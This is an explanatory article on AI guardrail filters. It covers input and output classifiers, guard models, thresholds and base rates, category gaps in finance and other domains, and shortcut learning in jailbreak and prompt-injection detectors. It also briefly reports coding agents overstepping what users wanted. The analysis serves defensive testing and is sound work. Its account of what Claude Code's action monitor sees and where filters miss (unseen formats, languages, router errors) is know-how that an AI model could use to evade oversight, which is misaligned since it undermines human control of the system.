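# Weak and inconsistent AI guardrails: how input and output filters fail and how to test their coverage

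## How input and output filters work

A guardrail is the set of filters and rules that an operator places around an AI model to stop harmful requests and harmful answers. A filter is software within a guardrail that reads text, media or a proposed action and then allows, flags or blocks it. Chat assistants, coding agents and customer-service bots run filters, sometimes several in a row, and a company that builds on another firm's model may add its own. Some writers use the word "guardrail" more broadly. Ramnauth, Brščić and Scassellati (2026), in *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains*, also count a model's training and written instructions. The narrower sense is more useful for tracing faults because an operator can test, replace or switch off a filter without changing the model, but can't do the same with refusals the model learned in training.

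Many jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards) work on models protected only by their training. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, generated 10,000 jailbreaks and tried them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Without filters, 86% of them worked. With one filter on the input and another on the output, 4.4% did. Filters don't stop every attack, and the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for the US Congress, concluded in its *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025) that no current generative AI system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards.

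### One request through the system

Suppose a student uploads lecture notes to a chat assistant and asks how research on snake venom led to captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. The question is harmless, but it is close enough to material about toxins to illustrate how the filters work.

The input filter runs first and usually checks more than the typed question. On Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks cover everything the model reads, including files, stored memory, content from connected services and web search results. A paragraph in a student's lecture notes could therefore trigger a block that the student's own question would not.

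If the input filter lets a request through, the model may still refuse it. Because this trained refusal is part of the model's answer, the operator has no separate setting for it and can change it only by changing the model or its instructions. The output filter then checks the answer, often while the model is still producing it, and can cut it off partway. Some systems instead use an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request.

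An assistant that can take actions also needs a check on its tool calls, which are the model's instructions to other software to run a command, fetch a page or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a check for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Fixed rules allow harmless tools, such as those that read and search files. Edits inside the user's project folder also pass, because the user can review and reverse them. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier with more than twenty default rules on what to block, such as rules against destroying data or sending it to outsiders.

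Anthropic deliberately gives this classifier the user's messages and the bare tool calls, but removes the agent's own prose and the results that tools return. Removing the prose prevents the agent from persuading the classifier to approve a bad action. The tool results are removed because they may contain prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or file to hijack the agent. The agent still reads those results, so a different filter scans them as they arrive and attaches a warning to suspicious ones. However, if the agent cancels a particular job that the user never named, the classifier doesn't have enough information to determine whether the agent looked the job up or made it up.

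The operator decides separately what happens when a filter flags something. It can block the request, as Anthropic does when someone tries to extract a Fable model's hidden reasoning, or it can have another model answer. When the biology filter on Fable 5.2 flags something, the system runs the request again on Claude Opus 5, a less capable model, and tells the user that it has switched. The student with the captopril question would then get a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. For offensive cybersecurity, the substitute is Opus 4.8. The response can also depend on how someone reaches the model. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically, but in the developer interface the request stops unless the developer has set up a fallback.

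Escalation passes the case to a slower filter or to a person. In Claude Code, the system returns a blocked action to the agent with the reason, so that the agent can look for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user. If no user is present, it ends the process. Suspension can apply to the account as well as the session. Anthropic says it watches for users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers and investigates them more closely, and *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions that "account trust signals" feed into its safeguards.

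### Kinds of filter and what they cost

The oldest kind of filter is the word rule, which checks text for banned terms or for a pattern such as the digits of a payment card. It takes almost no computation, and its decisions are easy to explain. But it doesn't account for context, so a rule against the word "kill" will block a programmer who wants to kill a frozen process. Rules work better when the possible inputs are few and known, which is why Claude Code can rely on a fixed list for read-only tools.

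Small classifiers learn from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains how the company builds the ones behind its Moderation API, a filtering service for developers. Staff collect thousands of safe and unsafe texts under a written policy, and the classifier learns to separate them. It infers the rule from what the unsafe texts have in common, without being given the policy. This makes it fast and cheap to run, but it has to be retrained when the policy changes. Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and the research model PIGuard are current examples that specialise in detecting attacks on the model they protect, such as prompt injections.

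A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to act as a filter. It typically has between half a billion and twenty billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that set a model's size). Most guard models have a policy taxonomy, a list of harm categories with definitions, and return a verdict along with the categories the text violates. For example, NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* covers 23 categories and nine languages and checks both requests and answers. Comparisons from 2026 still use Meta's Llama Guard 4, released in 2025 with 12 billion parameters, and Google's ShieldGemma from 2024. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard is also in use. The comparison table in *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, adds the newer YuFeng-XGuard. According to that table, NVIDIA's model and YuFeng-XGuard accept custom risk categories, while Llama Guard 4 and ShieldGemma do not.

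OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes that flexibility further. The developer gives it a written policy along with the text, and the model reasons about whether the text violates the policy. A gaming forum could therefore write a policy on cheating and apply it the same day. OpenAI says the model is slow and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still outperform it.

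A prompted judge is a general-purpose model that an operator asks whether a text is harmful. It needs no special training, but each verdict requires a call to a large model. An operator can avoid that separate call by asking the model that has just held the conversation. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) append a short instruction after each of Claude's responses and have the model rate the exchange. The conversation is already in the model's working memory, so the rating adds only a few words of output. On Claude Fable 5, this method catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1%. These figures measure agreement with another classifier, so they do not count harms that both miss.

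Probes need even less computing power. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it writes, instead of the text. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a system built around probes needed less than a fortieth of the computing power of their full exchange classifier. Fitting a probe requires access to the inside of the model, so a company that rents a closed model through a developer interface can't do it.

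The most useful price comparison comes from Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, who ran 33 filters from 17 developers through the same tests. A selection of their results shows how the kinds differ:

| Filter | Kind | What it looked for | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged | Seconds per item | Cost per 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | guard model | harmful requests | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 | $0.129 |
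| gpt-oss-120b | prompted judge | harmful requests | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 | $0.064 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | guard model | harmful answers | 95.8% | 0.0% | 0.13 | $0.086 |
| GPT-5.2 | prompted judge | harmful answers | 95.4% | 0.0% | 1.12 | $0.950 |
| PIGuard | small classifier | prompt injections | 92.1% | 0.3% | 0.21 | $0.019 |
| Lakera Guard | commercial detector | jailbreaks | 95.3% | 81.9% | 0.21 | free tier |

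On plain harmful content, the best guard models and the best prompted judges catch about the same share, so the choice depends on speed and cost. At these rates, checking a million answers would cost about $950 with GPT-5.2 and $86 with Qwen3Guard, or about $11 if the operator runs the guard model on many answers at once. The second of delay also matters because a chat user notices it on every turn. On jailbreaks, the dedicated detectors flagged far too many harmless prompts, while the general-purpose models did better at a higher price. Waibl and colleagues suggest that the specialised systems react to how an attack looks rather than the intent behind it.

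Filtering is a noticeable expense even for well-funded developers. OpenAI reports that its safety reasoning took up to 16% of the total computing power in some launches, and Anthropic's early 2025 filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

### Scores, thresholds and errors

Most learned filters produce a score, say between 0 and 1, rather than a plain yes or no. The score rises with the apparent likelihood of harm. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags whatever scores above it. A low (strict) threshold catches more harm than a high (loose) one, but it also flags more innocent users.

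Four numbers describe the result. Recall is the share of harmful items that the filter catches, and the miss rate is the share it lets through, so the two add up to one. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that the filter flags. Precision is the share of flagged items that were harmful. Recall means little without the false-positive rate, because a filter that flags everything has perfect recall. In the table, Lakera Guard comes close to flagging everything, although the harmless prompts in that test were mostly innocent requests written to resemble jailbreaks, and such requests are rare in ordinary traffic.

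Precision depends on something that no filter controls, namely how rare harm is. Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 queries and 100 of them are harmful. Its filter has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, which sounds respectable. It catches 90 of the 100 harmful queries. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which makes 9,999 false alarms. Of 10,089 flags in total, 90 are right, and precision is just under 0.9%. In general, if p is the share of harmful queries, r the recall and f the false-positive rate, then

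precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f).

When p is tiny, false alarms make up most of the denominator. Perfect recall would barely help, because the filter would catch only ten more harmful queries and precision would rise to just 1%. For half of the flags to be correct at 90% recall, the operator would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.009%, or one harmless query in 11,000.

Ordinary benchmarks cannot detect differences that small. Qwen3Guard's 0.0% false-positive rate for detecting harmful requests was measured on 300 harmless prompts. A filter with a true false-positive rate of 1% would raise no false alarms on 300 such prompts about one time in twenty, so even a filter with a perfect score is hard to distinguish from the one in the example, which raises 9,999 false alarms per million.

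Operators have an incentive to choose looser thresholds, because users report false positives without being asked, while misses go unnoticed unless the operator looks for them. Suppose the operator in the example raises the threshold until the false-positive rate falls to 0.1%, and recall drops from 90% to 70% as a result. False alarms fall from 9,999 to about 1,000, and precision rises to 6.5%, about seven times what it was. Users mostly stop complaining, but 20 more harmful queries get through unflagged.

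Anthropic's filters show how the need to limit refusals of harmless queries affects where thresholds are set. The first prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers withstood an estimated 3,000 hours of attack by 183 people, but it refused too many harmless queries to be practical. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) lists recalibrated thresholds among the changes that made the system usable. The revised version added only 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate on real traffic. For the next generation, Cunningham and colleagues started with a tolerable refusal rate. In their first tests, they set the thresholds so that the filters would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. That limit determined the filters' recall, which they then measured by paying people to attack the system.

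Retraining a filter can reduce both false alarms and missed detections, whereas moving its threshold reduces one at the expense of the other. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, it set the biology filter to block almost all biology queries, knowing that this would hurt legitimate users. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic then rewrote the filter's rules, with detailed exceptions for harmless uses, and retrained it, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%. A question like the student's about captopril should now pass. Anthropic wrote that the new filter would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gave no figure for recall before and after, so outsiders can't easily tell whether both error rates improved or one improved at the expense of the other.

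Operators also reduce the trade-off by putting filters in sequence. A fast first filter, set to be strict, checks everything, and a slower, better one checks only what the first has flagged. In the two-stage system that Cunningham and colleagues tested, about 10% of traffic reached the second stage. Refusing that many queries would make the system unusable, but checking them again is practical. OpenAI uses the same arrangement for biology and self-harm.

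The gain in precision still lowers recall somewhat, because a harmful item is now blocked only if both filters flag it. In Anthropic's figures for Claude Code, the first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. On 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. The sample is small, so the 17% is a rough figure, but a rise is expected. Anthropic found that in most of the misses the classifier had identified the danger but then treated a remark by the user as permission.

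Sending every flag to a person may not be safer, because reviewers become less attentive when most flags are false alarms. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers approved or rejected an agent's actions during a coding task. At one point the researchers swapped in a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while the automatic filter blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Nearly all the actions they reviewed were harmless, and they had stopped reading. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it was making the filter the default, and testers in a mock project have less to lose than engineers working on their own. Still, the setting alone can't easily explain such a large drop within a single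 session.

### Weak, inconsistent and mismatched guardrails

A guardrail can let harm through for different reasons, which a single miss rate does not distinguish. Suppose a film magazine's chat assistant has one firm rule, never to give away an ending. If its filter misses most endings however the reader asks, the guardrail is weak. If it catches them in typed questions but not in an uploaded review, the guardrail is inconsistent. If it reliably stops swearing but has no category for endings, the guardrail is mismatched because it detects the wrong harms for the product.

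Benchmarks are built to find weak filters. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* tested guard models on violence, hate speech, self-harm and similar content. A Qwen guard model with 4 billion parameters caught 84% of the unsafe items, while Llama Guard with 12 billion and gpt-oss-safeguard with 20 billion missed up to 75%, so size evidently made little difference in this test. Some of those misses may reflect disagreement about what counts as harm rather than weakness. For example, the benchmark counts profanity as unsafe, so a filter whose policy permits profanity will score a miss when it works as designed.

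A filter can score very well in tests and still fail on inputs the tests didn't cover. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic disclosed such a gap in a risk report. For 11 months, the company's biology classifiers did not run on its exchanges with contractors, so the quality of the classifiers made no difference there. A change of language or file format can cause a similar gap even when the filter is on.

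A guardrail is inconsistent when its protection differs between routes that carry the same risk. Some differences are justified because the risk differs too. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 passes questions about virology and toxicology to Opus 5, which may answer them, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less able to help with dangerous work.

A mismatch occurs when a filter was built to look for different risks from the ones that matter where it is used. A general-purpose policy on financial advice may accept an answer as long as it carries a disclaimer. Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, point out that a disclaimer may not satisfy the rules for an investment firm, which must keep its communications fair and balanced and its recommendations suited to the client. The existing open-source guardrails they tested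 failed to detect most of the risks that matter to such firms.

A stricter threshold or a better model can help a weak filter, but neither helps an inconsistent guardrail where the filter never runs. They also do very little for a mismatched guardrail, where a stricter threshold mostly produces more flags for the wrong thing. If the film magazine made its swearing filter stricter, the filter would still let spoilers through. To fix that, the magazine has to start from its risk profile, an account of the harms its product could cause, and check whether the filter has a category for each.

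## Risks the filter's categories leave out

Most filters learn a written policy taxonomy from examples. *Iris Content Guard* (Ovalle, Proud and colleagues, 2026) describes how Reflection, an AI developer, built a filter for its policy, which has 14 categories, including fraud, privacy, self-harm and chemical weapons. A jury of language models labeled 60,361 records by whether each request or answer broke the policy, and under which categories. Reflection trained the filter on those labels and on about 107,000 more records that a larger model had scored. The filter gives every text 14 scores, one per category, and by default flags the text if any score reaches 0.5.

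Like OpenAI's small classifiers, this filter learned the policy only from examples, including any that the jury mislabelled. Ovalle and colleagues found that the jury agreed with the majority view of three human annotators on 88% of requests and 83% of answers. A harm outside the 14 categories has no score, so the filter flags it only if it resembles something in one of them. Most of the film magazine's spoilers would pass, though one describing a violent ending might be flagged for violence.

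A filter can also miss a harm that its categories cover, because its training examples were in everyday language. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ExpGuard*, give the example of a "haircut", which in finance is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk. Someone who wants help hiding one is probably trying to mislead a lender or an investor, but a filter without the financial meaning has no basis for flagging the request. Choi and colleagues collected 2,646 technical terms from finance, medicine and law, used GPT-4o to write harmful and harmless prompts around them, and trained a filter on the result. It beat WildGuard, a general-purpose guard model from 2024, by up to 8.9% on requests and 15.3% on answers. Experts in each field labelled the test data, but the test prompts came from the same project as the training data, which favours the new filter.

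Two taxonomies may also define the same category differently. Ovalle and colleagues found this when they tested their filter on ten public benchmark sets. Two language models checked the benchmarks' labels against Reflection's policy, and both found a conflict for about 16% of the items. Most of these were items that the benchmark counts as harmful and Reflection's policy allows (792 of the 891 conflicting requests). Without the conflicting items, the filter's average F1 on requests rose from 0.82 to 0.94. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, and it is low if either is low. Some of the improvement may come from dropping items that were hard to judge. Even so, an operator who shares the benchmark's wider definitions should expect this filter to let through many items that the operator considers harmful.

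### The Bloomberg study

Gehrmann and colleagues at the financial data company Bloomberg ran the most detailed test of whether filter categories match the risks of one industry. They first wrote a taxonomy for the industry. Some of its categories, such as offensive language, are familiar, but others exist because of financial rules. "Financial services impartiality" covers tips on what to buy or sell and which broker to use, and "financial services misconduct" covers inside information and market manipulation. How much a category matters depends on the firm. Investment advice is the core business of some firms, but a software vendor whose assistant gives it may come under rules the vendor never expected.

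The test data came from four red-teaming events, in which participants with backgrounds in security, AI engineering and finance tried to make a system misbehave. The systems answered financial questions using news and company filings. Participants produced 10,400 inputs, of which annotators judged 5,898 unsafe. The systems produced 7,340 outputs, of which 772 were unsafe. To measure false alarms, subject experts wrote another 649 ordinary business queries that no filter should flag.

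Gehrmann and colleagues ran four guard models in two settings. In the default setting, each guard used its built-in categories, which the researchers matched to their own categories as well as they could. In the expanded setting, they added most of the missing categories, with descriptions, to the guard's prompt.

| Guard model | Unsafe inputs caught (default → expanded) | Unsafe outputs caught (default → expanded) | Ordinary queries flagged (default → expanded) |
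|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% → 2% | 1% → 0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% → 23% | 12% → 13% | 0.2% → 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% → 22% | 11% → 12% | 0.5% → 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma (9 billion parameters) | 10% → 35% | 2% → 25% | 0.0% → 32.8% |

By default, even the best guard missed 78% of the unsafe inputs. The longer prompt made a large difference only to ShieldGemma, which then caught 35% of them but also flagged about 213 of the 649 ordinary queries. Because harmful queries are rare in normal traffic, almost all of its flags there would be false alarms. With the added descriptions, ShieldGemma's recall on financial impartiality rose from zero to 73%, but it evidently didn't distinguish requests for stock tips from the ordinary questions that financial staff ask.

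The expanded prompt still left out discrimination, irrelevance and prompt injection, which explains some of the remaining misses. Prompt injection was the largest category, with 1,687 unsafe inputs. But no guard caught more than 24% of the unsafe inputs involving confidential disclosure, even though the prompt described that category.

Gehrmann and colleagues suspect that naming the category didn't help because the guards had been fine-tuned too closely to their own taxonomies. The guards' prompts list categories, but their training examples all illustrate the developer's categories. A model can learn what counts as violence from thousands of labelled cases without relying on the description. When an operator adds "confidential disclosure" to the list, the model has only a one-sentence description and no examples, and its training has given it little practice in judging from a description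 alone.

The guards also did badly on risks their categories were supposed to cover. Bloomberg's taxonomy groups violence, weapons, drugs, self-harm and similar subjects under "social media headline risk". Llama Guard 3's F1 score fell from 0.94 on its developer's own test to 0.34 on headline risk, ShieldGemma's from 0.83 to 0.55, and AEGIS's from 0.76 to 0.58. Gehrmann and colleagues accept that definitions differ somewhat but, having looked at individual cases, don't think this explains most of the drop. So missing categories don't explain all of the study's low recall.

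A filter that uses a general taxonomy can also block too much. An assistant that summarises companies may need to discuss lawsuits or a history of child labour, and the filter may flag subjects that a financial expert considers routine.

All four guard models date from 2023 or 2024, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to how one released this year would perform.

### Coverage in other domains

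Finance was not a special case. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, tested 19 guards in eight domains, starting from more than 150 real policy documents, such as platform rules, bar association guidance and financial regulators' reports. They used GPT-4o to extract over 1,000 rules from these documents. Language models with few safeguards then wrote examples that broke each rule, and a further step turned these into harmless examples on the same topic. Here are the F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the guards:

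| Guard | Finance | Law | EU data protection (GDPR) | Code generation | Cybersecurity | Social media messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B (IBM) | 90.4 | 80.2 | 78.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 71.1 |
| WildGuard (AllenAI) | 86.5 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 76.0 |
| Llama Guard 2 (Meta) | 64.6 | 62.2 | 64.4 | 51.0 | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 58.5 | 56.6 | 6.0 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 62.1 |
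| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 1.9 | 2.8 | 7.2 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 38.7 |
| Azure Content Safety (Microsoft) | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 20.2 |

Azure Content Safety, OpenAI's text moderation service and the smallest ShieldGemma caught none of the finance examples, which covered fraud, insider trading and money laundering. Granite Guardian caught 86% of them with only 3 billion parameters. Kang and colleagues suggest that its training may have concentrated on regulated business content. If so, the other guards lacked suitable training data, and making them bigger wouldn't have been enough.

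Middling F1 scores are easy to misread because about half of the examples are harmful, so a filter that flagged everything would score about 67. Llama Guard 4 caught 60.6% of the harmful finance examples, but its F1 of 58.5 implies that it also flagged nearly half of the harmless ones. It was probably reacting to the subject more than to the violation. Kang and colleagues also report that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 has a better average score than the 8-billion-parameter version, and take this as a sign that size matters little. However, the smaller model scores between 46 and 52 in every domain, roughly the same as tossing a coin.

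Upgrading a guard doesn't reliably widen its coverage. On rules drawn from Instagram's policies, the average F1 of the Llama Guard series rose from 0.29 in the first version to 0.61 in the fourth, and its F1 on misinformation rose from almost zero to 0.69. But its F1 on hate speech peaked at the third version and then fell slightly, and while Llama Guard 2 caught 60% of data protection violations, Llama Guard 4 caught only 3%. An operator who relied on the older model for privacy and upgraded without testing would have lost nearly all of that protection.

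Most of the guards in this benchmark are also from 2023 and 2024, with Llama Guard 4 among the newest. The test violations were written to break a given rule, so they may be more clear-cut than those of real users. In that case, the scores would overstate how well the guards catch real violations.

### Dividing the categories among specialists

In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that learning every category an operator needs to filter is too much for a single model. Some categories need very different rules. For example, an agent that deletes emails without permission has done something unsafe, even though nothing in the text is hateful, violent or sexual. They think training one model on such different rules blurs the boundaries between them, a problem they call task interference.

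The GuardZoo benchmark tests guards across many kinds of harm. It merges nine existing datasets into 32,460 samples under 15 categories. Three language models from different companies labeled the samples using the same taxonomy, but their labels fully matched on only 20,133. Human annotators had to settle the other 12,327, or 38%. More than a third of the unsafe samples belong to several categories at once.

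Without further training, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) correctly classified 70% of samples as safe or unsafe, but its average F1 for naming the right category was 3.9 out of 100. Much of the low F1 comes from a difference in vocabulary, since Meta had trained the model on another taxonomy. After Mo and colleagues fine-tuned it on GuardZoo's examples, its average F1 rose to 68.8.

RouteGuard uses a router, a language model that reads each conversation and decides which specialists should check it. The five specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. RouteGuard's best F1 score for categories was 71.0, against 70.5 for the best single model trained on the same data, which is weak support for the idea that one model can't learn all the category boundaries.

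The results for individual domains show why the overall gain is small. The agent-safety specialist, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 94.4 in its domain, while a single model more than ten times its size scored 83.1. On social risks, the larger single model scored higher, 74.2 to 70.7. So rules about actions may interfere with rules about content much more than rules about different kinds of content interfere with each other. Reflection's filter also suggests that one model can distinguish overlapping categories if its training accounts for the overlap. For instance, when a record is labeled "fraud" but not "illegal activities", training doesn't treat the missing label as proof that the text was legal.

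On two datasets that Mo and colleagues kept out of training, RouteGuard had an F1 of 53 with all category decisions pooled, against 46 for the best single model. But when every category counted equally, both systems scored only about 30, less than half their scores on data similar to their training data.

Specialists have a clearer advantage when the policy changes. Mo and colleagues added one domain at a time and found that single models got worse overall at naming categories as they learned new ones. RouteGuard needed only a new specialist and a router update with 20% of the data, and the older specialists stayed unchanged. The film magazine could add a spoiler specialist this way. The router is the weak point, because no specialist checks a conversation that the router misclassifies as safe.

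### Guard models that read a written policy

Guard models that take a written policy, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, are meant to make most of this retraining unnecessary. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a system in which each request can specify its own categories and threshold. A bank could focus on data leaks and fraudulent advice, and a site for fiction writers could turn off the political filter.

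Putting a policy in the prompt still doesn't work for a guard that wasn't built to apply one. In *AdaGuard*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026) tested several guards on DynaBench, a benchmark of 543 cases with user-defined rules. Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters caught 2.25% of the violations, even with the rules in its prompt. The same model caught 94.9% of ordinary harmful requests in Waibl and colleagues' comparison, so Bloomberg's finding extends beyond the guards of 2023 and 2024. DynaGuard, a model of the same size built to apply user-defined rules, caught 68.9%, and the general-purpose GPT-5.2 caught 74.9%.

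Feng and colleagues trained a guard, AdaGuard, on pairs of examples in which an agent takes the same action under two policies, only one of which forbids it. A model that ignores the policy gets one example in each pair wrong, so AdaGuard had to learn to use the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to images, checking whether a guard changes its decision when the policy changes but the image stays the same.

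On 1,000 agent records with policies of up to 100 rules, the largest AdaGuard model was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.1% for GPT-5.2 and 64.1% for DynaGuard. GPT-5.2 caught more of the violations (93.8% against AdaGuard's 82.2%), but it also flagged about 42% of the records that complied with the rules, while AdaGuard flagged about 3%. On DynaBench, DynaGuard beat AdaGuard by 80.1% to 76.8%. AdaGuard and DynaGuard each did better on the benchmark its own developers made, which suggests that even these guards adapt to the style of policy they trained on.

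Results also vary with the subject of the policy. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.84 on custom finance policies and 0.86 on tax policies for a guard that accepts either a written policy or a new taxonomy. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3 scored 0.83 on both. These scores are far higher than any in the Bloomberg study, though the test cases were different and may have been easier. On a custom policy for a game, the Nemotron model scored only 0.72 in its default mode.

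Guards that can read a policy they are given seem to be less accurate than a filter trained on that policy. Ovalle and colleagues gave Reflection's policy to several such guards and set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items. The smaller gpt-oss-safeguard caught 66.1% of harmful requests and 35.4% of harmful answers. Shieldstral, a small guard from the French company Mistral, caught 40.4% and 65.7%. Reflection's own filter, which was trained on the policy, caught 78.6% and 93.2%. The comparison favored Reflection's filter because Reflection wrote both the policy and the test. Another reason for the gap is that guards that reason before answering tend to produce scores very close to 0 or 1, so a small change in the threshold can't remove only the doubtful flags.

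Long policies bring the routing problem back. *Jev-Guard* (2026) arranges policies in a tree, picks the branch that applies and judges the case under those rules alone. This takes about a quarter of a second. It chose the right branch in 93.1% of cases, so about one case in fourteen went to the wrong one.

The most realistic test so far, *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), used a policy that a company enforces. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave various models its policy of about 3,000 words. On 1,000 random posts, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 0.14 with its own categories and 0.24 with Bluesky's. The general-purpose Llama 4 model that Meta built it from scored 0.44, so safety training apparently made the model worse at applying someone else's rules. Shieldstral found 96% of the harmful posts but flagged 34% of all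 posts, although people judged only 2.7% to be harmful. Both guards were at a disadvantage because they were designed mainly for conversations with AI. The sample also had so few harmful posts that finding or missing one changes recall by about four percentage points.

Google's Gemini 3.5 did best. It caught two-thirds of the harmful posts, and slightly more than half of its flags were correct. When the models received only the names and short descriptions of the categories, they flagged far too many posts. When Majumdar and colleagues added detailed rules on what each category includes and excludes, the models flagged roughly half as many, and F1 improved by up to 25%. The film magazine would therefore do better to 
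spell out whether its "no spoilers" rule covers a film's trailer, a famous ending from 1941 or a reader who has already seen the film.

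## Why filter test scores do not carry over to new prompts

A filter with the right categories can still do much worse in use than in tests. Suppose the film magazine trains a spoiler filter on 5,000 spoilers from a fan forum and 5,000 harmless texts from studio press releases. Because the forum posts are full of slang and the press releases are polished, the filter could separate the two almost perfectly by tone, without learning anything about endings. The filter will also do well on a tenth of the texts set aside as a test, because they come from the same two sources. In use, it may then miss a polished spoiler and flag a slangy question about showtimes.

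Researchers call this shortcut learning. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data without any real connection to it. Filters for AI models are prone to learning shortcuts because many public datasets are entirely harmful or entirely harmless, so any feature that identifies the dataset also predicts the label. AdvBench, for example, contains only harmful requests, and the Enron collection contains only ordinary office emails.

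### Leaving out one dataset at a time

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) measured how much this inflates test scores. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 samples, 47% of them malicious, covering jailbreaks, prompt injections, plain harmful requests and ordinary prompts. The filters were probes on the activations of four language models.

The usual test is cross-validation. The researcher shuffles all the samples, divides them into five parts, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each part has served as the test. Every dataset therefore appears in both training and testing. In leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO), the researcher removes a whole dataset before training and then tests on it. For datasets D₁ to D_K, which together make up D, the score on dataset i is

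LODO_i = Metric(f_{D∖D_i}, D_i),

where f_{D∖D_i} is the classifier trained on everything except D_i, and Metric is any measure of success, such as accuracy. Fomin merged two similar datasets and ran the procedure for each of the resulting 17.

The study's main measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the classifier scores a random malicious prompt higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ordering gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation, so it misranked about 4 pairs in 1,000. When the test dataset was left out of training, the AUC fell to 0.912, or about 88 misranked pairs in 1,000. Across the four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 for Gemma-3-27B to 0.165 for Qwen-3.5-2B.

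The 0.912 pools scores from 17 separately trained classifiers. Their scales may not match, which could account for some of the drop. But accuracy on individual datasets also fell, sometimes steeply:

| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | jailbreaks, hijacked instructions and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
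| Qualifire | jailbreaks, role play and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | harmless office emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | prompt injections and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| SafeGuard | manipulated context and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |

The probe flagged about 17% of ordinary Enron emails when its training data did not include that collection. Results on unseen attacks also varied unpredictably between models. For one set of injections planted in tool results, recall was 98.9% with Llama-3.1-8B and zero with Qwen-3.5-2B.

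Datasets with only one label can't be the whole explanation, because Fomin still found an average accuracy gap of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix harmful and harmless prompts. A mixed dataset can also have regularities, such as a template that its creators reused for many attacks. For example, *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) reports a detector that was right on 100% of a random test sample, but 70% of those test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. When the researchers kept three types of attack out of training, accuracy fell to 75.5%.

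### Finding shortcuts and trying to remove them

To look for shortcuts, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into many features, each of which ideally stands for one concept. The probe gives every feature a weight. If a feature is a real sign of an attack, its weight should stay about the same whichever dataset is missing. Fomin's retention metric is the smallest share of the weight that remains:

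r_j = min over i of ( w_j^(−i) / w_j ),

where w_j is the weight of feature j after training on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight without dataset i. One feature kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

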